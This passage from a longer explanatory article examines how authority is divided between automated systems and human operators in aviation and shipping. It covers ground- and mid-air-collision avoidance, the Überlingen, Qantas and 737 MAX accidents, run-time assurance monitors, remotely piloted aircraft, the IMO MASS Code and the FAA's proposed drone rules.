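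A simplified example shows why recovery from a dive cannot wait for the pilot. A fighter diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity offsets about 1 g, and the remaining 4 g bends the flight path into a circle with a radius of roughly 1,000 metres. The aircraft loses about 130 metres before it is level. If rolling upright takes one second, the whole recovery needs about 230 metres. A warning that gave a dazed pilot five seconds to react would have to sound 500 metres higher, where fighters on low-level training flights would set it off constantly.

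Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units, lists the design rules for automatic ground collision avoidance in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions ranks third because pilots have to accept the system. If it pulled up during an attack run when the pilot had the ground in sight, it could ruin the mission or cause an accident, and pilots would turn it off. So the designers set it to act only after the point when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. They accept that it will fail to prevent some crashes, for example where the map is wrong, so that it almost never intervenes unnecessarily.

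Flight tests near the end of development included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that in May 2016 a foreign trainee passed out during a manoeuvre and the aircraft rolled upright and recovered by itself. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Neither organisation dates its figure, so the higher one may be newer.

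These saves are the best evidence for letting a machine act first. It is usually hard to tell whether an ordinary safety feature prevented a particular accident, but an unconscious pilot in a steep dive had very little chance of surviving without the system. The evidence covers only a narrow case, in which the ground doesn't move, the map is mostly right, and pulling up is nearly always the correct response.

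### A machine that outranks the controller

Other aircraft are harder to avoid than mountains because they can manoeuvre too. TCAS first announces nearby traffic and may then issue a **resolution advisory**, an instruction to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the equipment, the units coordinate by radio so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". This works only if neither crew does the opposite of its instruction.

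On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. In *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, uses recordings to reconstruct the last 50 seconds before the collision.

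| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly | |
| 36 | Crew starts down; TCAS calls "climb" | TCAS calls "descend"; crew starts down about two seconds later |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS calls for a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew tells the controller about its TCAS descent |
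| 8 | TCAS calls for a faster climb | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev crew noticed the contradiction before the collision, which killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. A pilot seated behind the commander said TCAS had issued a climb command, and the instructor in charge answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller did not know what commands either TCAS unit had issued. When he repeated his instruction, he also said the other aircraft was on the Tupolev's right, although it was on the left.

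The BFU found two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew descended against the TCAS instruction. It also blamed the organisations involved. For years, the Swiss air navigation company had let one controller work alone at night while the other rested, leaving nobody to catch a mistake. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it would be unfair to say the crew broke a clear rule.

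In an earlier warning, two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people aboard nearly collided on 31 January 2001 after a trainee controller gave one of them an instruction that conflicted with TCAS. Albright, a pilot who writes accident case studies, notes that under US rules, crews were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, while international rules did not address the question.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, gave TCAS resolution advisories precedence over controllers' instructions in November 2003, as MiGFlug's *Überlingen* recounts. A pilot must now follow an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the crew reports the manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. Stall and ground-proximity warnings still take precedence over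 TCAS advisories.

Under this rule, a TCAS instruction overrides the controller's, but the pilot still flies the aircraft. This makes sense because TCAS has more recent information than the controller's radar and has already coordinated with the other aircraft. Letting crews veto TCAS would bring back the danger seen at Überlingen, because the other crew couldn't predict whether they would obey it.

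Airbus has also automated the manoeuvre on the A380 and A350, and on A320s and A330s that have the feature installed. The autopilot can fly it while the pilots watch, and they can disconnect the autopilot. This removes the pilots' reaction time and the risk that they turn the wrong way. It should also reduce overcorrection, which can injure passengers or create a new conflict.

### Landing without a pilot

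TCAS and Auto GCAS return control to the pilot after seconds, but Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft, can fly the rest of the trip. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically if the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on the weather, terrain, runway length and remaining fuel, announces the emergency over the radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot who recovers can switch it off.

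Garmin Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, on a Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* reports that the aircraft rapidly lost cabin pressure after departure. Its emergency descent mode engaged, and Autoland then landed it at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) confirms that neither pilot was incapacitated. heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told ABC News that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control (*Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st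 use*, 2025).

The landing shows that the system can bring a real aircraft down safely outside a test programme. King Air Magazine adds that the aircraft dated from 1984 and had received Autoland only ten months earlier, so the technology does not require a new aircraft design. The landing is much weaker evidence that the system can replace a collapsed pilot, because two conscious people were watching and could have intervened. The automated radio messages still reported pilot incapacitation, which the system had inferred only from a lack of response. That error is harmless if it only brings help, but it would be serious if it locked out a healthy crew.

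### When the software trusts bad data

Every system described so far acts on sensor readings, whether or not they are correct. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people aboard when its nose suddenly dropped. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the cause to false spikes in the data from one of three units that measured airspeed, angle of attack and other values.

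Airbus had planned for a faulty unit. The flight-control computers compared all three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two strayed from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. But when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers accepted a false high value and pushed the nose down as they would for an aircraft about to stall.

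The captain immediately pulled back on the sidestick, but it had no effect for about two seconds because the software was carrying out its own command. The aircraft fell about 150 feet before it began to respond normally, and 690 feet over 23 seconds in all. The drop threw most people who were not strapped in against the ceiling and injured at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder drop came less than three minutes later, and again the stick had no effect for at least two seconds.

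After the second drop, the computers went into alternate law, and the captain flew by hand to the nearest suitable airport. The crew never worked out which unit was at fault. Fault messages kept scrolling, and false stall and overspeed warnings sounded constantly. Engineers on the ground suggested switching off one of the flight-control computers, but this did not stop the warnings. The ATSB records that Airbus later redesigned the algorithm so that no single unit could corrupt its output. In the meantime, Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault.

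The ATSB knew of no other case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, and judged a worse outcome very unlikely. The accident is therefore a poor argument for removing envelope protection, which has probably prevented more harm than it caused here. But it weakens the claim that a pilot can always step in, because the captain's correct response had no effect for those two seconds.

A different voting rule would have coped with this fault. Bartley describes how the 777's computers take the middle of three radio-altimeter readings, so one wrong reading can't move the result outside the range of the two good ones. But voting doesn't help if two sensors fail in the same way. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in position as it climbed out of Bilbao. They agreed with each other, so the computers rejected the good one. The software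 pushed the nose down, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent by holding the stick back. They later switched off an air-data unit to put the aircraft into alternate law. Rogers's wish for a simple override looks more reasonable after this case, although the crew needed to stop the computers from acting on false data rather than to pull more g.

#### The 737 MAX

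The worst failures of this kind happened on the Boeing 737 MAX, which had conventional controls. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and set further forward, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to compensate. When the angle was too high with the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

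MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time. It could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilot corrected this with the trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS waited five seconds and moved the tail again if the false reading continued. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the motor from trimming nose-down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' manuals.

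On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a replacement angle-of-attack sensor that read 21 degrees too high. The crew countered MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down, more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The day before, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft, used two switches to cut power to the tail motor, and completed the flight. But that crew had a third pilot to help, and nobody had told either crew about MCAS.

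Boeing had told airlines about the cutoff switches before an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people aboard. The crew used the switches, but with the motor off they had to turn a wheel by hand to move the tail, and the air loads at high speed made the wheel too stiff to turn. Flight data suggest that they then restored the power and MCAS activated again.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and deal with it quickly. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested this assumption without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off. The aircraft was grounded in the United States for 20 months. The redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors and stays off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It acts only once per event, and the pilot can always overcome it with the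 control column. Pilots also have to train for it in a simulator.

MCAS had no hard limit like those on Airbus aircraft, and the MAX crews had two ways to counter it, but its repeated commands overwhelmed them. The Qantas pilots had no override, but the false command ended in under two seconds, and most of the people injured were not wearing seat belts. How much the software could do on one bad reading, and how often it could repeat it, mattered more than whether the pilots had an override, so a system should not be judged by that alone.

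### A simple monitor over a complicated controller

Aircraft makers usually prove before the first flight that flight-control software meets its requirements. That is hard for software trained on data, because nobody can inspect every rule it follows. With **run-time assurance**, engineers instead leave the complicated part unproven and surround it with simple parts that they can prove. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), published by the standards organisation ASTM, sets out how to do this, mainly for unmanned aircraft.

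In one design for a drone that steers by a neural network, an input manager first checks the sensor data, including whether independent measurements fit the way the drone can physically move. A safety monitor then tracks how the network affects the drone's behaviour. Designers set the monitor's threshold inside the real safety limit because recovery takes time. When the drone crosses the threshold, the monitor commands a switch to disconnect the network and connect a recovery function, such as a basic autopilot that climbs and circles. It can reconnect the network later if the behaviour becomes acceptable. The network can have any design, provided that the other parts meet the normal standard of proof.

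ASTM uses ground collision avoidance as a worked example, and its design also allows a person to serve as either the complicated controller or the recovery function. If the pilot is the controller, the monitor supervises the pilot, much as Auto GCAS does. If the pilot is the recovery function, the machine flies until it reaches a threshold and then hands over. The second arrangement is far more demanding because it depends on the pilot being ready in the time available.

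The method would have caught some of the failures above. An airliner's angle of attack cannot jump by tens of degrees and return within a second, so a check against physical motion should reject spikes like those on the Qantas flight. Frozen vanes are harder to detect because a steady false value can look plausible. The monitor would need to compare the vane's reading with independent data, such as the aircraft's speed, weight and pitch.

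Run-time assurance also works only where the monitor can recognise the danger and some recovery will still succeed. A mountain on a map meets both conditions. However, the monitor cannot recognise a new radio mast that is missing from the map, and no recovery may be possible if an engine fails just after take-off. ASTM's design also assumes that several monitors on one aircraft do not compete for the same controls. A monitor that makes the aircraft climb away from the ground could steer it into the path of another aircraft that a second monitor is trying to avoid. Weber describes the US Air Force's solution, which is to combine its ground and air systems into one so that the software accounts for both dangers before it moves the aircraft.

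## The case for command from a remote station

The person in command of a ship or aircraft does not have to be aboard. IMO takes this view, as do the operators of large remotely piloted aircraft and companies such as Kongsberg, a Norwegian maker of ship control systems, and Ocean Infinity, which surveys the seabed. They agree that someone must answer for every voyage or flight, but think that person can work remotely with enough information about the vehicle and its surroundings, the authority to decide, and a working link to the vehicle.

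Command from a remote station has practical advantages. A survey boat with nobody aboard needs no cabins, galley or lifeboats, so it can be much smaller and burn less fuel. A remotely piloted aircraft can stay up longer than any pilot could stay awake, because crews on the ground change shifts. A ship's officer who works ashore can go home and sleep properly after each watch, which would help with the fatigue that affects both ship and aircraft crews.

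The weak point of remote command is the communication link. A pilot in a cockpit may fall asleep or misread an instrument, but a failed antenna cannot cut them off from the aircraft. Remote command is therefore only as safe as the vehicle's behavior when the link fails. Aviation has more experience with lost links than shipping does.

### Flying from the ground

A **remote pilot station** is the ground equivalent of a cockpit. Some stations have a stick and throttle for flying by hand. In others, the pilot types in a height, heading or route and the autopilot follows it. This is called supervisory control. The **command-and-control link** carries the pilot's commands to the aircraft and returns its position, speed, engine readings and often camera pictures. It usually also carries the pilot's conversations with air traffic control, relayed through the aircraft's own radio. The link can be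 direct radio when the aircraft is within sight of the station, but it normally goes through a satellite when the aircraft is beyond the horizon.

Satellite links add delay to remote control. Many communications satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, so a signal travels at least 72,000 kilometres up and down, which takes 0.24 seconds at the speed of light. Video takes that long to reach the pilot, and the pilot's correction takes just as long to reach the aircraft, so the aircraft responds nearly half a second late even if the pilot reacts instantly. Compressing video and processing commands can bring the total above a second. An aircraft flying at 100 metres per second covers 50 metres in half a second and 150 metres in 1.5 seconds.

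The satellite delay hardly matters in cruise, because the autopilot holds the aircraft steady, but it matters a great deal in a gusty landing. A pilot steering by hand would be responding to a tilt that had already changed, and would tend to overcorrect. The US Air Force has dealt with this on its Predator and Reaper aircraft by having a crew near the runway take off and land over direct radio, while a distant crew flies the rest of the mission by satellite. Newer aircraft can land automatically, which is the compromise that Sheridan and Verplank described for underwater robotic arms.

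Remote pilots also cannot look out of the window. Under the rules of the air, pilots are expected to see other aircraft and keep clear of them, even when controllers are separating the traffic. Remote pilots use **detect-and-avoid** equipment instead. Like TCAS, it predicts which aircraft will come too close, but it can also use radar or cameras to find those without a transponder. An American technical standard for large unmanned aircraft defines "too close" as roughly 35 seconds from the closest approach and on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. The display shows the pilot which headings and heights would keep the aircraft clear.

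The pilot needs the warning well before that boundary. They have to notice it, agree a turn with the controller if there is time, and send the command, and then the aircraft has to turn. If the other aircraft still gets dangerously close, some systems can fly a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre automatically, as the Airbus autopilot does with TCAS. The case for automating that manoeuvre is stronger for a remotely piloted aircraft, because the pilot would otherwise have to command it over a link that adds delay and may have failed.

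### What an aircraft does when it loses its link

Links often drop out briefly, and an aircraft that turned for home each time would disrupt the traffic around it. Operators therefore set a decision time, and the flight continues if the link returns within it. Otherwise, the aircraft treats the link as lost and starts a procedure that its crew loaded before take-off or updated during the flight.

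If the control link fails, an aircraft in the United States can transmit the transponder code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that nobody is commanding it. An aircraft that loses its link typically keeps to its cleared route for a set time, then circles at a holding point while the equipment tries to reconnect. If it can't, the aircraft goes to a chosen airfield and lands automatically, or waits within range of a crew there who can land it by direct radio. The last resort is flight termination, in which the aircraft deliberately comes down in an area expected to be empty. Small drones may use a parachute.

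When the link is lost, the remote pilot can no longer talk through the aircraft's radio, so they telephone the controller. The controller can move other traffic out of the way if the aircraft follows the plan. For this reason, a predictable route is often better than one the aircraft chooses for itself. The aircraft might find a better airfield, but nobody on the ground would know where it was going.

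The lost-link procedure is also software, and it can fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from following the procedure, and it flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. In September 2009, the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reapers in northern Afghanistan because it had stopped responding and was about to leave the country. These are old military cases, so they are weak evidence of how often a modern aircraft would fail this way, but they show why a regulator should ask for proof that the lost-link procedure works, as well as the link.

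### The international rules for remote aircraft

ICAO has written its standards in parts, beginning with aircraft, and all of them start to apply in November 2026. Freight News (2021) reported that ICAO's Council had adopted certification requirements for remotely piloted aeroplanes and helicopters and for the stations that control them, effective in July 2021 and applicable from 26 November 2026. A remote pilot station therefore gets the same kind of scrutiny as a cockpit, since a fault in either can bring the aircraft down.

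Standards for the link were also adopted in 2021. A document from the ITU, the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies, describes them as covering ground and satellite links in six frequency bands. They include security checks that would be unnecessary with a pilot in the cockpit. The aircraft must be able to confirm that a command came from its own station, that nobody altered it on the way, and that it isn't a recording of an earlier, genuine command.

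ICAO then added rules for operators of remotely piloted aircraft as Part IV of Annex 6, the annex to its convention that covers aircraft operations. According to Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, Part IV became effective in July 2024 and becomes applicable on 26 November 2026. Operators will need a certificate, much as airlines do. The rules support international flights in controlled airspace and at controlled airports, alongside ordinary traffic, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*.

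The new part applies to ICAO's *Annex 6* category of certificated aircraft on international flights, so it does not govern the small drones that most people have seen. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, an aircraft flying without a pilot aboard still needs special permission from each country it flies over. Countries that cannot meet an ICAO standard may declare a difference instead of complying, so practice is likely to vary for some years after November 2026.

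### A master ashore

Shipping now has a single text for the same problem, the MASS Code. Since 1 July 2026 it has applied to cargo ships covered by the main safety convention, SOLAS, which generally means ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. The code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" rather than "must". According to IMO (2026), the master retains overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even from ashore.

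Under its preamble, the IMO code applies to a ship only if it has autonomous or remote technology that adds to or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform. The code then covers those functions, even if people aboard still handle the rest. A good autopilot alone does not bring a ship under the code.

Everyone responsible for managing such a ship, whether aboard or ashore, should be able to understand what the system is reporting, supervise it and check its decisions, and intervene or override it. They should have "ample time" and enough information to grasp the situation before they take control. A separate chapter turns this into requirements for the software. The software should give accurate and unambiguous information, let a person check the status of each task at any time, and confirm that a command has taken effect. It should also let the person take over quickly enough to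 minimise risk and disruption.

The code gives no figure for ample time, and it would be hard to choose one, because a remote operator might have 20 minutes to deal with a ship approaching in open water but less than a minute in a harbour entrance. The designer has to work out the time for each situation and show that a person can act within it. The code doesn't establish that people can do this, but it at least requires whoever wants approval to prove it.

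Under the rules on command, each ship should have one human master at any given time. Several people can hold the post in turn during a voyage, so a master in Norway could hand over to one in Singapore, as long as the second first has time to become familiar with the ship and its situation. The master may be in a remote operations centre unless there are "crew or persons on board", in which case the master should be aboard too.

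This exception largely limits shore command to ships with nobody aboard. A company that cuts its crew from 20 to four can move some watchkeeping ashore, because the code allows people aboard and ashore to share a watch, but it can't move the master. The rule is understandable, since people aboard may have to fight a fire or abandon ship, and someone there needs the authority to order it. But the wording covers any person, including a technician who comes aboard for a repair. It is also hard to reconcile with the chapter on search and rescue, which says a crewless ship should have equipment that people in the water can use by themselves, shelter for those it picks up, and a way for them to talk to the remote centre. Once a survivor climbed aboard, the ship would have a person on board but no master. Presumably no flag state would treat that as a breach, but the text leaves the decision to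 them.

The decision to approve the voyage plan also stays with the master. A navigation system can draw up the plan, but it should not use or change it until the master has checked and approved it. In the terms used earlier, the master is in the loop for the route and can be on the loop for the steering, including turns to avoid collisions.

### The centre, the link and the override

A remote operations centre should have its own certificate for each ship it operates. The ship's certificate lists the centres approved for it, and if a centre loses its certificate, the authority that issued it should also review the ship's. The centre should be secure against intruders and have enough qualified people for every watch. Operators should always know whether the link is working, which systems they can control and where the ship is being controlled from. Two places should never be able to control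 the ship at once, because it might partly obey conflicting orders, such as one to turn left and another to turn right.

Remote operators need at least the qualifications that the international training convention requires of seafarers, plus training in remote work. A flag state can treat the remote centre as an extension of the ship's bridge, so that the same watchkeeping rules apply there. At the meeting that adopted the code, one delegation objected that nobody yet had enough experience of remote centres to decide this, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The working group kept the provision. The objection seems fair, because an officer on the bridge can feel the ship roll, hear an engine change note and walk to the window, and it is not obvious which of these a screen has to replace.

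A flag state may also accept remote work as equivalent to time at sea when an officer renews a certificate. This is convenient for officers who have moved ashore, but it means that someone could keep renewing a certificate for years without going to sea. Bainbridge's warning about unused skills applies to such officers more than to most.

The code lists the qualities that matter in the link, such as capacity, delay, reliability and data integrity, and lets each project set the values. Delay matters less at sea than in the air. A ship moving at 12 knots covers about three metres in half a second, which is negligible outside a berth or lock. Capacity matters more, because it takes several cameras to provide a view of the sea good enough to replace a lookout. The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity then falls further, the ship should send the most important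 data first, following a ranking set in advance.

IMO's report notes some delegations' view that the code does not deal sufficiently with connectivity and with who governs the networks. They thought it also needs an analysis of network capacity and an oversight mechanism like the one for maritime distress radio. The worry is reasonable, because even if a shipowner fits two antennas, both may depend on one satellite company, whose outage would cut off communication with many ships at once.

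Under the code, anyone at a place from which navigation can be controlled should be able to override the navigation system by means that are simple, immediate and independent of the system itself. A master on the bridge can have a lever wired directly to the steering gear. An override from shore can bypass the navigation computer, but it still has to travel over the communications link, so it is unavailable when the link has failed.

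A ship should also ignore a working link if intruders have taken over the remote centre. Their commands will look genuine, so the code calls for a separate way to cut the centre off. The ship then enters a fallback state, or another centre or someone aboard takes control. The first centre regains control only after its security has been checked.

### One lost link, step by step

Suppose a small container ship with nobody aboard is making 10 knots along a coast at night. It steers itself and avoids other ships, while a master ashore supervises. It is linked to shore through the mobile phone network and by satellite, and its operational envelope requires at least one of these links. The times and failures in this example are invented, but the responses follow the code.

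| Time | What fails | What the ship does | What the master ashore can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The mobile link | Switches to the satellite link at full capacity and reports that it has no spare | Supervise as before; consider a port with better coverage |
| 02:20 | Part of the satellite link's capacity | Stops sending video, and keeps sending position, radar tracks and alarms | Supervise with less detail; still override |
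| 02:25 | The rest of the satellite link | Leaves the shipping lane, slows down and holds position in a place chosen beforehand | See that the link is down; telephone the coastguard and nearby ships' agents |
| 03:10 | One of the two thrusters holding it there | Starts to drift, then drops anchor | Send a tug |

The ship is in a degraded state until 02:25, when losing the second link puts it into a fallback state. The drift at 03:10 triggers the contingency plan.

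The ship has to complete the last two steps without help, so the code calls for machinery that tolerates a lost link, a power supply that lasts through the fallback state, and an anchor that works automatically or remotely. A ship drifting at one knot towards shallow water 1.5 nautical miles away will reach it in 90 minutes. A tug that needs three hours would arrive too late, and an anchor that only a remote operator could release would be of no use without the link.

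The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it cannot do so after 02:25. The operators have to infer from the silence that the ship is following its plan, although the silence would be the same if it had caught fire. A separate, inexpensive low-capacity beacon that reported only the ship's position and state would let them tell the difference.

The designer decides how long the ship should wait before treating the link as lost. A 30-second wait avoids needless stops, and the roughly 150 metres the ship covers in that time at 10 knots is acceptable in most places. In a narrow channel, stopping may be dangerous because a stationary ship blocks the traffic behind it, so the fallback there might be to continue slowly to the next wide stretch. The code allows for several fallback states, and more than one should be available at any time where the risk assessment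 calls for it. In all of them, the ship remains bound by the collision rules and has no privileges over other vessels.

Liam Talbot, an engineer who co-chairs a group on autonomous ships at the Institute of Marine Engineering, Science and Technology, considers fallback "possibly the most complex part of the Code". The institute's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* explains that somebody has to decide which measurements mark the boundary of safe operation, how the ship will detect that it is approaching that boundary, and what evidence would show that the fallback is still safe. Talbot thinks these questions are demanding for a coastal survey vessel and considerably harder for a harbour tug working among crewed ships. The code sets goals and leaves engineers to find ways of meeting them. He does not regard this as a fault, but he is concerned that each supplier and regulator will interpret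 the goals differently, so that evidence accepted for one ship is not accepted for the next.

### Ships at work, and who is aboard them

*Yara Birkeland* is the best-known test of remote command. The 80-metre battery-powered container ship uses Kongsberg's navigation equipment and carries fertiliser from a factory in southern Norway to a port a few miles away. When the fertiliser company Yara announced the ship in 2017, it expected remote operation in 2019 and full autonomy in 2020. The ship entered commercial service in 2022 with a crew aboard. The project fell behind schedule even though it should have been an easy case, with one short, sheltered route between the same two quays and an owner that controls the cargo.

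Some smaller vessels are designed to work without anyone aboard. Kongsberg supplied two of them, the 24-metre *Reach Remote 1* and its sister, to the Norwegian company Reach Subsea for inspecting pipelines and other equipment on the seabed. People ashore navigate each vessel, and others steer the underwater robot that it lowers. Ocean Infinity also runs small uncrewed craft, but its 78-metre ships sail with reduced crews, while staff at a centre in Southampton do some of the survey work they would once have done at sea.

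Japan has tried the approach on ordinary commercial ships through MEGURI2040, a programme backed by the Nippon Foundation. In early 2022 the container ship *Suzaku* made a round trip of about 790 kilometres between Tokyo Bay and Ise Bay, through some of the world's busiest waters. It steered itself for most of the way, with a crew aboard who could take over. The programme's second stage uses four vessels and two remote operations centres, according to IMO's report. One of the vessels is a passenger ferry, and these ships have also sailed with crews.

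So the vessels that sail with no one aboard are small, slow and cheap to lose, and the larger ones have kept people aboard. This order is sensible, because a 24-metre boat that loses its link can do far less damage than a container ship. But success with a crew standing by shows only that the navigation system usually works. It does not show what would have happened when the crew stepped in if they had not been there, or who would have dealt with a blocked fuel filter.

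Most of these vessels also fall outside the MASS Code as written. The Reach Remote vessels are too small, *Yara Birkeland* and the Japanese ships work on domestic routes, and the code does not cover passenger ships. IMO has invited governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, and they can also apply it to domestic ships. Until more governments do, there will be few ships operating under the code to learn from.

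### Whether these ships are autonomous

The code's title describes the ships as autonomous, and the code defines "autonomous" equipment as able to determine control actions without human intervention. Yet under the same code, the people responsible should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, without risk to the task. A critic can fairly say that a machine that needs somebody permanently ready to take over is a supervised machine. Calling it autonomous then obscures the work of the people ashore, and may lead an owner to employ too few of them. The supervisor's job is also the passive monitoring that Bainbridge warned about.

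Defenders of the code reply that autonomy comes in degrees. Michael Kei, a vice president of ABS, makes this argument in *MASS Momentum* (2026). He describes the industry as moving away from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards a range of supervised, autonomous and remotely supported operations, and calls autonomy "a continuum that still relies on human involvement". ABS earns money from certifying such ships, but his description matches both the code and the ships in service. The word "autonomous" applies to a function, such as avoiding collisions, so a ship can have some autonomous functions while people still oversee it.

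That is a good answer to the complaint about the name, but a weaker one to the complaint about the job. Nobody ashore can literally meet the requirement to be always able to take over, because links fail, and the code's chapters on connectivity and fallback assume that they will. The requirement is consistent with those chapters only if "always" means "whenever the link works" and the ship can operate without a supervisor the rest of the time. A ship that can do so for an hour during a link failure could presumably do so for an hour when its supervisor is busy. Owners will notice this, and it leads directly to the proposal that one person should supervise several ships.

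Some governments object instead that the code neglects the people whose jobs would disappear. The Cook Islands told the committee that it had not considered the human element sufficiently, and asked how IMO would ensure a fair transition for seafarers, many of them from developing countries. A safety code is probably the wrong place to settle that question. But if fewer people go to sea, fewer will gain the experience that the code expects of masters and remote operators.

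### From a voluntary code to a binding one

IMO intends to gather evidence on the voluntary code during what it calls an experience-building phase, and then write a mandatory version. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), governments will submit data from ships using the code, and IMO will look for evidence that it needs changes. Shipping Australia, an industry body, compares the phase to a stress test because nobody has tried the code in practice.

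In May 2026 the committee agreed on holding this phase but not on how to run it. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and South Korea proposed a three-stage process modelled on the one for ballast water rules. Others wanted to keep the burden of reporting low. Binding training standards will also wait for the results. For now the code has only general provisions on training, and guidance is to follow during the phase.

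The committee is due to consider the framework for the phase at its next session, on 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). Work on the mandatory code is due to start in 2028, and IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Some delegations have said that the quality of the rules should matter more than meeting the 2030 date. So few ships operate under the current code that there may be little evidence to base the rules on by then.

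## The case for one supervisor over many vehicles

Drone-delivery companies such as Wing and Zipline want one person to supervise many aircraft at once, and so does Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no pilot aboard. They argue that if each aircraft handles everything urgent itself, the person on the ground has only slower decisions to make, such as whether to stop flights before a storm, and can make them for a whole fleet.

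The motive for having one pilot supervise many drones is economic. If a delivery drone's round trip takes 15 minutes, a pilot who watches one drone can complete four deliveries an hour, far fewer than a van driver could make in a town. With 20 drones, the same pilot can complete 80. Delivery companies can also point out that a small drone carries nobody, so an occasional forced landing usually does little harm. That argument doesn't apply to air taxis such as Wisk's, which carry passengers.

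Ordinary American drone rules (*14 C.F.R. § 107.35*) bar anyone from flying, commanding or acting as the visual observer for more than one drone at a time. Companies need special permission from the FAA to exceed that limit, and some have received it. The agency's proposed Part 108 would make operating several drones per person routine.

### What Part 108 would change

Part 108 would cover drones that fly beyond their operator's visual line of sight (BVLOS), generally no higher than 400 feet. They could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, including cargo. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, a company would need approval for the area where it flies, and would have to ensure adequate communications coverage there and have procedures for a lost link.

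The company would fill two main posts. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of all its flights, and flight coordinators would watch the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate. According to Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, a coordinator would need five hours of supervised experience on the particular model, and five more every 12 months to stay current. Coordinators could work up to 50 hours a week and 14 hours a day, which is a long time to monitor drones that rarely need intervention.

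Coordinators would have little manual control. They would give high-level commands, such as "return" or "land", and the drone would carry them out automatically. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. One counter-proposal, published by DroneXL (2025), would keep most of Part 108 but also allow low-risk flights flown by a certificated pilot, either by hand or on a simple pre-programmed route.

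The objection is reasonable for a pilot inspecting one bridge, who may need to move the drone a metre to see a crack. Manual control is much less useful for a fleet, because a coordinator of 20 drones who starts steering one by hand stops watching the other 19. The counter-proposal would therefore conflict little with fleet supervision, since it concerns a different kind of work.

Part 108 would also change who is responsible. Under present drone rules, the remote pilot in command is responsible for each flight. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) describes a shift of responsibility from that person to the company and its managers. The operations supervisor would be the "final authority" on safety, a phrase that aviation law normally applies to the pilot in command. However, the supervisor might not be watching any particular flight. The shift is sensible up to a point, because the company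 chooses the software, the working hours and the number of drones per person, and a coordinator with too many drones can't fix that alone.

### What the drones would do by themselves

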